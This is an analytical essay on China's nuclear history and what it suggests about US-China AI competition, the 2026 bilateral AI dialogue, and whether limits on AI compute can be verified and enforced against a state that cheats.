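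China acquired nuclear weapons without joining the arms race, and for decades it kept one of the smallest arsenals of any nuclear state. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes how badly American intelligence overestimated the arsenal's growth. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was still in the low 200s.

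#### Why China is building now

China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now. It has also built some 320 silos for long-range missiles. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, although growth has slowed. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China added only about 20 in 2025. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that China will reach parity. The Pentagon once projected 1,500 warheads by 2035 but has since dropped that projection from its reports, and even that number would be less than half of the current American stockpile.

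Zhang attributes the expansion to a change of enemy. After 2011 Beijing came to regard the United States as its main adversary, and feared that American weapons could destroy most of China's missiles on the ground while missile defences stopped the rest. A simple calculation illustrates the problem. The number of warheads that reach their targets after an enemy strikes first is

N × s × m

where N is the size of the arsenal, s is the share that survives the attack and m is the share that gets past missile defences. Suppose China wants four to arrive. If a tenth survive and there are no defences, it needs 40 warheads. If only a twentieth survive and defences stop half of those, it needs 160. The arsenal has quadrupled but the aim is the same.

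Tong Zhao, a specialist on China's nuclear policy, sees a broader political aim. According to Semafor's summary of his account, Beijing believed that looking weak invited American assertiveness, and it wanted to undermine Washington's confidence in its dominance. Limits on American missile defences could persuade China to stop building if Zhang is right, but they might not be enough if Zhao is.

The Chinese government said in November 2025 that it "never has and never will" take part in a nuclear arms race. If racing means building more because of what a rival is doing, Zhang's evidence suggests that China is closer to racing now than it was in the 1980s, even without seeking parity. A state can join without racing, and China seems to have chosen to race some fifty years after it chose to join. It could do the same in AI, where a government content to follow some months behind the frontier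 today might start racing if it decided that American AI threatened its survival.

### Why other states left

#### South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. Its white minority government, which denied most citizens the vote, made six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s. It faced international isolation and feared Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa, especially the Cuban troops in Angola.

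That threat faded when Cuba agreed in 1988 to withdraw its troops and the Cold War began to end. F. W. de Klerk became president the following year and ordered the destruction of the bombs, which had become an obstacle to better relations with the West. He was also preparing to negotiate an end to apartheid. Some historians suspect that he and his ministers did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a black majority government.

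South Africa regained trade and diplomatic ties, though foreign governments were mainly rewarding the end of apartheid. De Klerk shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1993, the year he revealed the programme, and became a deputy president under Nelson Mandela. The rulers had already decided to give up their monopoly on power, so the case is weak evidence about how a regime that intends to keep its monopoly would behave.

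#### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil both had military governments that developed ways to enrich uranium outside international inspection, but neither country built a bomb. Historians still dispute how seriously either meant to make weapons. The two were rivals for influence in South America but were not close to war, and their generals began to reduce the tension by settling a dispute over hydroelectric dams in 1979 and signing a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980.

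Civilian government returned to Argentina in 1983 and to Brazil in 1985. The new presidents had debts to manage and good reasons to curb the armed forces, and they visited each other's secret nuclear sites. In 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a shaft that the military had dug for a nuclear test. The next year the two countries set up a joint inspection agency.

Argentina and Brazil gained access to foreign technology and a regional trade bloc, and kept their reactors and their ability to enrich uranium. Neither had a superpower's protection, as Solingen notes, so a guarantee from a strong ally was not essential. Military rulers began the reconciliation between the two countries, but elected governments completed it. It is unclear whether the generals would have opened their own projects to inspection.

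#### Libya

Gaddafi sought nuclear weapons from about 1970 and never came close. By the 1990s United Nations sanctions over the bombing of an airliner at Lockerbie were hurting the economy, and opposition was growing at home. Braut-Hegghammer found that he spent the decade trying both to get the bomb and to rejoin the world economy, which does not fit Solingen's division neatly. American forces invaded Iraq in March 2003, and in October Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In December Gaddafi gave up the programme as part of a wider settlement with the United States and Britain.

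The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, and oil companies returned. But Gaddafi received no binding promise that foreign powers would leave him in office. When he attacked an uprising in 2011, the United States, France, Britain and their partners bombed his forces, and rebels killed him that October.

Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Washington had tricked the country into disarming by promising security and better relations, and had then attacked it. After a nuclear test in January 2016, North Korean state media said that Saddam and Gaddafi had been destroyed because they gave up their nuclear programmes. In 2022, Kim Jong Un's government passed a law that rules out giving up its own nuclear weapons.

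Gaddafi's fall gave Kim a strong reason to keep North Korea's bomb, but it cannot have caused North Korea to build one, since the country had already tested one in 2006. According to the Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics*, other dictators may now have a personal interest in keeping their nuclear programmes, because two who ended theirs lost both power and their lives.

The lesson from Libya is partly misleading. Braut-Hegghammer thinks foreign governments would have been much more reluctant to bomb a nuclear-armed Libya, but Gaddafi traded away a failing programme that had not yet produced a weapon. Keeping it would have meant more years of sanctions and probably would not have given him a weapon by 2011. Rulers can still reasonably conclude that they should not exchange something that protects them for promises a foreign government can later break.

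#### Gorbachev's cuts

Mikhail Gorbachev slowed the nuclear arms race without giving up the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. A 1987 treaty with the United States eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it, and the United States destroyed 846. In 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same. In July 1991 he signed a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons.

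Gorbachev had concluded that the United States was unlikely to attack and that a smaller force would be enough to deter it. Military spending was also a heavy burden on a stagnant economy, and the price of oil, the main Soviet export, collapsed in 1986. Luck helped him overrule the generals. When a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square in May 1987, Gorbachev used the humiliation to dismiss the defence minister and other senior officers.

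Gorbachev won American arms cuts in return, along with better relations with the West and some foreign loans. But hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to overthrow him in August 1991, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. Economic failure and nationalism in the Soviet republics did far more to cause the collapse than arms control did. Still, China's Communist Party has studied it closely, and Xi has blamed the collapse on the Soviet party's loss of faith in its own ideology. A Chinese leader may therefore see Gorbachev's concessions to Washington as one of the mistakes to avoid.

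The cuts did not rule out another race. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Kristensen and Korda's estimate of usable warheads worldwide rose by about 130 in the year to January, partly because they revised their figure for Russia.

#### What outsiders can offer

Mehta finds that outside pressure works best when governments threaten sanctions, offer rewards that let a leader save face, and keep military force as an option. Libya fits this pattern well, but South Africa fits it less well because the threat it faced disappeared and its rulers were changing the political system anyway.

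These methods work only if the target is weaker than the states pressuring it. No government can credibly threaten to invade China to stop an AI programme, and sanctions on China, the world's largest exporter, would hurt the states that imposed them. Outsiders have more influence over the Gulf monarchies, which need American chips and protection.

### How AI competition differs

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the scholars who discuss the "arms race" label think it does not fit AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology. A nuclear weapon has few uses besides deterring or destroying an enemy. Argentina and Brazil could give up the option of a bomb and keep nuclear power, but a state that gave up all advanced AI would lose software for its factories, hospitals and army.

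A state might instead give up only superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the ordinary economy, and that states have successfully verified agreements about such technologies. This may be true of a secret military project, but it is less plausible for the current frontier, where companies sell their most capable public models to millions of customers and use the income to train the next ones.

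#### When a state has enough

Mao could name a number of bombs that would be enough, and his successors stopped building when they thought they had reached it. Under the formula above, such a number exists because once enough warheads are sure to reach their targets, another thousand add little. The number can rise if an enemy improves its defences, but it does not depend directly on how many bombs the enemy has.

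AI for policing or factory inspection can also be good enough, whatever foreign laboratories release. But a state that fears superintelligence cannot safely stop at any level while a rival continues, because how much is enough depends on the rival's progress.

The difference matters most to the state in second place. A country with 200 bombs that can survive an attack can deter one with 5,000, so a state with fewer nuclear weapons does not need to catch up. In the race models' terms, secure retaliation keeps the winner's advantage, W, low. Superintelligence could remove that protection, but if progress in AI is gradual and rivals can copy each advance, the state in second place may be almost as safe as China was with its small arsenal.

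#### Laboratories, secrecy and proof

Governments built the first nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, but private firms build most of the best AI. A government that wants to stop developing AI must therefore control several companies whose income depends on continuing. China has the power to do that, as its treatment of Manus and Ant Group showed. But Hymans's findings suggest that the work could fall behind if Beijing moved it into one state project run by officials who valued loyalty above expertise. The project's managers might also hide this from the leadership, as Saddam's scientists did. However, Nie Rongzhen's example shows that a Chinese state project can succeed if someone powerful protects the experts.

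Nuclear programmes leave physical traces. Seismometers detect most underground explosions, and satellites can photograph silos and large enrichment plants. Even so, Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's estimate of China's warheads only by assuming that China has made as many as 160 warheads for its new silos. Large AI data centres are visible from space too, but a photograph cannot show what their chips are training. South Africa could melt down its uranium cores under guard and let inspectors account for the metal. But a finished AI model is a file, and a government that deleted one would struggle to prove that it had kept no copy. This is why proposals for checking AI limits concentrate mostly on chips.

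Secrecy may also give the leader less time than it hopes. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies obtained the Manhattan Project's secrets. Ord concluded that even security as strict as the project's would not stop key ideas about AI from leaking, so rivals would stay close behind and the leader would have little time for safety work. Distillation and open-weight models also make copying easier.

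#### Harm without a decision to attack

Nuclear weapons cause most of their harm when somebody uses them. Accidents have brought some close to exploding, but a warhead cannot plan or act on its own. Governments could therefore build thousands and rely on fear of retaliation to prevent their use. An AI that its makers could not control might cause a disaster even if nobody chose to attack, and threatening to retaliate against another country would not stop it.

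A state that stops building uncontrollable AI removes one possible source of disaster even if no one rewards it, though it remains exposed to a foreign accident. A nuclear power usually lacks this reason to hold back. The benefit to Libya of giving up its nuclear weapons programme came from how other states responded, since not having a bomb did not in itself make Libya safer.

Leaders also find nuclear danger easier to believe in than AI danger, because everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, and governments may disagree for years about whether it could.

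### Whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence

The AI race may become part of nuclear competition. A country might lose its ability to strike back if a rival's AI could find its submarines and mobile missiles, disable its command networks or guide much better missile defences. Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing depends on this, because superintelligence would give a decisive advantage over nuclear powers only if it could defeat their deterrents and arrived as a sudden leap that rivals had no time to match.

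The condition is demanding. Suppose a country hides 40 nuclear missile launchers, and an attacker must destroy all of them to be safe. If AI gives the attacker a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.95^40 = 87 per cent.

At 99 per cent accuracy, the chance that at least one launcher survives is still 33 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is 4 per cent. The real chance could be far lower if all the launchers shared one weakness, such as a communications system that AI could break into. It could be higher if the defender used AI to improve its decoys and concealment.

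A government may build more warheads, spread them out or prepare to fire sooner even if it is not certain that its deterrent will fail. Zhang reports that, according to the Pentagon, China has begun to develop launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors detect an incoming attack instead of waiting for it to land. This protects the missiles but leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether the warning is real. AI might help them spot false alarms, but it might also produce them.

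The fear of losing a deterrent is also the main reason Katzke and Futerman give for a possible attack on an American superintelligence project. They note that Chinese strategists write about "asymmetric strategic stability", in which both countries remain vulnerable even though their arsenals are unequal. A Chinese leader who believed AI would end American vulnerability would have reason to worry long before the technology worked.

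China's arsenal therefore affects how dangerous it is for Beijing to lose an AI race. As long as Chinese leaders trust their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, an American lead in AI does not let Washington dictate terms to them. If they lose that trust, they have reason to race in both AI and nuclear weapons. China's nuclear expansion might then make AI restraint easier for Beijing, while a large American missile defence system might make it harder. Nobody has shown that Chinese leaders connect their nuclear and AI decisions in this way.

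#### The 2024 statement on human control

On 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently. This was the first such joint statement by the two countries' leaders.

Both governments could agree to human control of nuclear launches without giving up much, because neither is known to have wanted a machine to launch its missiles. An autocrat also has a special reason to keep the launch decision for himself. China is thought to store nearly all its warheads apart from their missiles. Kristensen and colleagues add that Xi's purge of officers, including leaders of the missile force, makes it unlikely that he would hand warheads to the military in normal times. A leader who is that wary of his generals would be very unlikely to let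 software decide whether to launch.

The statement is not a treaty and has no inspections. It does not define human control or cover AI that analyses warnings or recommends targets. Under its terms, a leader with six minutes to act on a computer's advice would still be in control. Kristensen and Korda report that experts assume AI now has mainly supporting roles in nuclear forces, such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, but every nuclear state keeps its command systems secret.

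Even so, the two rivals were willing to rule out one use of AI while they competed in almost every other. The danger was specific and threatened both, and neither had to accept a permanent disadvantage.

### Nuclear lessons that still apply

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons did not meet the last of those conditions. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have put an international body in charge of all dangerous nuclear work. Only the United States had the bomb, and it would have given up its weapons after the controls were in place. Hatz cites a RAND analysis by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. China could see an AI pause that froze the current American lead in much the same way.

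The NPT succeeded two decades later. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and shared an interest in keeping the bomb from others. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding of what stability in AI would mean. Waiting for that would be risky, since mutual vulnerability in AI could come after a disaster, or never. However, governments do not need equal capabilities to agree. China joined the NPT in 1992, when it had a tiny fraction of America's warheads, because the treaty let it keep a force it considered sufficient.

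States have a better record of cooperating on safety than of surrendering the technology, but this cooperation has limits too. Hatz describes work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on American efforts to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple methods were easier to share than complex ones, which demanded much more trust because engineers had to work closely together and risked revealing secrets. Rivals could probably exchange a warning about a dangerous AI behaviour more easily than the tools for controlling their best models.

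The record of withdrawal is less encouraging for persuading secure dictators, because no authoritarian ruler who intended to stay in power indefinitely has given up a working nuclear arsenal that the country built itself. De Klerk gave up the bomb as he prepared to share power, elected presidents completed the South American withdrawals, and Gaddafi surrendered a programme that did not work. Gorbachev kept thousands of warheads. China's decision to stop building in the 1980s is a better precedent for AI, because the party kept what it thought it needed, faced a weaker threat from Washington, and did not have to admit that it had left a race.

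## Negotiated limits and whether an authoritarian state can be held to them

China stopped enlarging its nuclear arsenal in the 1980s without promising anyone anything. A negotiated limit on AI would require Beijing to make a promise to its main rival and let that rival check that it was kept. By December 2026 China and the United States had agreed to talk regularly about AI and to warn each other about incidents, but neither had agreed to limit what it builds.

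### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The first step came in May, when Trump visited Beijing. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" of best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. The official texts contain no agreement on guardrails. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef and poultry but does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman, who said only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments.

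The two governments had held AI talks before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington treated those talks as specialised work on security risks, while Beijing treated them more as a way to steady the whole relationship. The talks did not continue after the American government changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. If Beijing still sees AI talks that way, it may value them even if they never produce a limit, and may suspend them over an unrelated dispute. It suspended climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan.

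In September the heads of two leading American AI companies called for a slower pace. Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown, though he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and argued that slowing frontier AI development would require cooperation between the United States and China. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI also cut back development and wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

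Both governments objected at first. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Beijing and Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help the United States. They may have had different slowdowns in mind. China would catch up if only American companies slowed down, but the United States would stay ahead if both countries slowed down while Washington kept tightening its chip controls.

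The tone had softened by the time Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September. Chinese and US officials had just held a first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both, along with an agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text,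 however, uses "AI" throughout.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would tell the other. A working channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. For example, if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network during a badly run test, a quick call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack.

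Calls between governments in a crisis only help if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart. Chinese local officials also have reasons to hide bad news from their superiors, so Beijing might learn of an accident at home too late to warn anyone.

American officials did not want the talks to lead to limits. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

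#### The November meeting

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Six days later Washington announced its new rule on chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention a military agreement. In it, Xi calls on both countries to guard against the security risks of AI and make sure that it "always remains under human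 control".

The two accounts do not contradict each other, but only the American one describes a commitment about military AI. Even that account is ambiguous, because a drone that chose its own target would break a rule about "any" military decision but perhaps not one about "major" actions. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear launches, but it is weaker evidence of what Beijing has accepted, because the two governments have not confirmed the same commitment, as they did in 2024.

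Neither account of the Shenzhen meeting describes a session of the AI dialogue or the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Because the first AI dialogue took place within the trade consultations, a collapse of the truce could also end the AI talks.

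#### China's proposed world organisation

China also wants AI rules that more countries help write. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposal emphasises shared technology, common standards and help for poorer countries, and it would not cap the size or ability of anyone's models.

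An international AI organisation suits a state in second place. China would gain influence over standards and win friends among countries that cannot afford American AI, and its own laboratories could carry on as before. The United States is unlikely to join, because Kratsios has rejected any "globalist scheme of control". A slowdown would depend mainly on the two countries that build the best models, so even a large organisation could do little to bring one about without both of them.

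### Why the state behind might want a limit or refuse one

Whether a limit helps the country that is behind depends on its form. Suppose the United States has 72 units of AI compute and China has 10, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of their shares of the world total. If both countries froze their compute, the United States would keep about seven times as much as China for as long as the agreement lasted. If the agreement let each country double its compute and both did, the ratio would stay the same but the gap would grow from 62 units to 124. If the agreement capped each country at 20 units, China could double its compute, while the United States would have to give up 52 of its 72 units.

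Washington would almost certainly refuse the cap at 20. China has reason to refuse the freeze, which would make its inferior position permanent, but it might accept if it expected to fall further behind without one. American companies invest far more than Chinese ones, and AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap quickly.

Japan accepted an unequal limit of this kind in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which let it keep three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each keep. Japanese admirals had wanted a better ratio, but the United States could easily have outbuilt Japan, and it promised in return not to fortify most of its bases in the western Pacific. In December 1934, when the armed forces had much more power in Tokyo, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits had lasted more than a decade, but they failed when Japan's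 rulers decided that accepting a weaker navy was worse than competing.

#### The argument that a slowdown is containment

Many Chinese critics see proposals for a slowdown as a way to hold China down. In their view, American companies took the lead with the best chips, Washington then denied those chips to China, and Americans now propose rules that would prevent others from catching up. The Communist Party was willing to cooperate, but not on terms that kept China behind. In June, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing Chinese AI and deliberately putting up barriers to cooperation. That same month the party's newspaper called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States, Tian reports in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*.

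Amodei's position makes the Chinese suspicion reasonable. He wants Beijing's cooperation in slowing frontier AI development, but he also wants to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power. If American companies wrote the safety tests used to decide when development could resume, they would have a say over when China could move ahead.

However, a proposal can serve American interests and still address a real danger. A system that escaped its makers' control would threaten China regardless of who had proposed the limits. The containment argument therefore gives China good reason to demand better terms, such as looser chip controls or a cap that lets it catch up, but little reason to refuse every limit.

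Chinese specialists who favour cooperation mostly suggest smaller steps. Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. According to *China, US launch AI dialogue*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, a Tsinghua University scholar calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She suggests exchanges on how to test models, rehearsals for an AI emergency, shared terminology and a way to report incidents. Neither country would have to stop building anything to take these steps, and they would need much less inspection than a cap.

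### The claim that Beijing would sign and cheat

In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank known for its work on nuclear deterrence, argued that Beijing would sign an AI agreement and then cheat. Differences between the two political systems make this a serious possibility. If an American laboratory secretly broke a treaty, an employee might tell a journalist and Congress could demand documents. A Chinese engineer who exposed a secret project could go to prison for revealing state secrets. The treaty might therefore bind the United States more tightly than China.

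The worst precedent is the Soviet Union, which joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments began to understand its scale only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The convention had no inspectors who might have found the programme sooner.

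China's record is mixed. In September 2015 Xi promised President Barack Obama that China would not hack foreign companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The security company FireEye found far fewer Chinese intrusions by the following year, although the decline had begun before the promise. In 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China was breaking the agreement.

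How closely a treaty partner needs watching depends on what it could gain. Let G be the gain from cheating undetected, L the loss from being caught, and q the chance of being caught in time to stop the project. Cheating pays if

(1 − q) × G > q × L

so a treaty deters it only if q is at least G / (G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough. If a government thinks that secretly building superintelligence would be worth nine times what it would lose by being caught, the treaty needs a 90 per cent chance.

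A government gains less from cheating on a treaty if it fears losing control of its own secret AI project. Leaders who share the fear behind the treaty therefore need less monitoring than leaders who sign to please Washington. Xi's statements about human control are some evidence that Chinese leaders share that fear, but they can make such statements without giving anything up.

The type of regime may matter too. Jessica Weeks found in 2008 that many authoritarian governments, though not personalist ones, can make believable threats because powerful insiders can punish a leader who backs down. Weeks studied threats in international crises rather than treaties, but by the same reasoning, a promise from a collective leadership is probably more reliable than one from a leader whom nobody can remove. By this standard, Xi's growing personal power makes Chinese promises less reliable.

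Beijing has its own reasons to doubt that an AI treaty with Washington would survive the next American election. Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying, and the Geneva AI talks did not outlast the Biden administration.

### When local officials and firms break the rules

Beijing might also fail to keep a promise it meant to keep. China had agreed to end production of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, because it destroys the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists reported that world emissions of the gas were rising again. Researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China, where foam makers had used the gas illegally because it was cheap. The Chinese government sent inspectors and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 emissions from the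 region had fallen back to their earlier level.

Chinese firms had broken a national ban for years before instruments outside China detected the violations, and the government acted once the evidence was public. AI training is harder to detect this way because it releases nothing that a neighbouring country can sample.

#### The ban on Bitcoin mining

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is a closer test, because the government tried to shut down one of its own computing industries. Miners compete to earn new coins by solving mathematical puzzles on specialised computers. In May 2021 a committee of the State Council ordered a crackdown, partly because of the financial risks, and provinces concerned about energy use closed mines or cut off their power. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, estimated China's share of the world's mining power.

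| Date | China's share of world Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% |
| May 2021 | 44% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

Many machines did stop. The network's total computing power, which anyone can estimate from how fast it solves puzzles, roughly halved between May and early July. Some Chinese miners shipped their machines to Kazakhstan or the United States.

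But China's share probably never reached zero. Cambridge locates miners through the internet addresses that connect to some large mining pools, and a miner can use a foreign relay to appear to be abroad. The Cambridge researchers doubted that so much capacity could have returned within a month. They suspected that many miners had continued in secret and then become less careful about hiding. Underground mining also lasted, and in November 2025 Reuters reported, citing the data company Hashrate Index, that China had about 14 per cent of world mining.

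Some miners had powerful protectors. Xiao Yi, the party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, helped a company that ran about 160,000 mining machines and used about a tenth of the city's electricity. He had officials falsify statistics and reclassify the company's power use to hide the mining. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for abusing his power and taking bribes.

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining shows that Beijing can quickly close most of a computing industry but struggles to eliminate the rest. Frontier AI should be easier to police because it is harder to spread across many sites. A mining machine works alone and needs only a slow internet connection, whereas the chips that train a large model usually need very fast connections between them. New methods for training across distant sites could reduce this difference.

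In other respects, a limit on AI would be harder to enforce than the Bitcoin mining ban. China's leaders did not need Bitcoin mining and were glad to see it end, whereas they regard AI as essential to growth and military strength. Any country could also monitor the Bitcoin network's total computing power from outside, but there is no similar public measure for AI training. Most importantly, the ban tested only whether Beijing could stop private firms and local officials. A rival would also worry that Beijing itself was running a secret AI project, and the mining ban provides no evidence about that.

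### Whether anyone could hide a large AI project

The usual reply to the cheating argument is that compute is hard to hide. Suppose a government wanted to secretly train a model with 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, roughly the scale of the largest training runs of 2025, and to finish in 100 days. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. The number of chips needed is

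5 × 10^26 / (8.64 × 10^6 seconds × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 145,000.

With cooling and other equipment, the chips would use about 200 megawatts, a fifth of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Satellites could see the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines. Intelligence agencies might also notice the orders for chips, transformers and memory.

But large data centres are now common, so finding one would prove little. Inspectors would also need to know how many chips China had at the start. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of China's smuggled chips differ by about 1.3 million H100s, enough for nine such training runs at once. A Chinese declaration could therefore omit a dangerous number of chips without contradicting any foreign estimate.

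No single method of verification would be enough, but each has different blind spots.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images, electricity records | Large data centres and their power use | What the chips are doing, and small or disguised sites |
| Records of chip production and sales | New chips that never reach a declared site | Chips smuggled before the agreement, and secret factories |
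| Visits to declared data centres | Missing or extra chips | Undeclared data centres |
| Location checks built into chips | Chips that someone has moved abroad | Older chips, and chips that someone has altered or disconnected |
| Monitors on the connections between chips | Many chips working together on one large model | Training methods that need little communication |
| Records of training that inspectors can repeat | False descriptions of what a chip was doing | Work on chips outside the system |
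| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Secret projects and false records | Projects whose staff are too loyal or afraid to talk |

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has spent at most five travelling each way, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. A chip taken to another continent cannot reply in time.

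Checking what a chip has been doing is harder. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a full record of the training, and inspectors could repeat a small part of it to see whether it produced the same snapshot. They would need to check only a random sample of chips. If 1 per cent of a site's chips took part in an illegal run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time.

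*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, concludes that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Combining methods improves the chance of detection. Three methods that each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat would together have an 88 per cent chance, if they failed independently. Baker and colleagues note that developers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these tools. An agreement signed now would have to begin with cruder methods, such as counting chips and switching off whole data centres.

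#### Why closed states resist inspectors

An authoritarian government has reasons besides its AI projects to keep inspectors out of a data centre, since the same building may hold police files, censorship systems and military software. Inspectors who learned how the police find dissidents could help dissidents avoid detection. Secrecy can also protect a weak state. An accurate count of China's chips, for example, would show the United States how far behind China is.

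Relying on whistleblowers for verification poses a deeper problem, because Beijing would have to let its scientists report secret government projects to foreigners without punishment. China's espionage law, which it widened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security. A ruling party that has broken up most independent groups would be reluctant to give its best engineers a protected way to report to a foreign organisation.

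China has already objected to checks inside chips. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor. Nvidia denied it. Chinese officials would probably be less suspicious of a device that both countries had designed and could take apart, but nobody has shown that such a device would be secure against either government.

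China has accepted some international inspections and rejected others. It has allowed hundreds of visits under the treaty banning chemical weapons, which lets a host country cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. In July 2021, it rejected a World Health Organization plan for further research into the origin of Covid-19 that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. The chemical inspections follow agreed rules and apply to every member, while the Covid plan singled out China and could have led to it being blamed for a pandemic. China would be more likely to accept an AI agreement if inspectors received only the answers they needed, such as whether a training run exceeded the limit, and if American data centres faced the same checks.

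American companies would also resist, because their models and training methods are worth a lot of money. But they could argue their case in public, and Congress or a court could settle the dispute. China's security services would probably object in private, so outsiders might never learn why talks had stalled.

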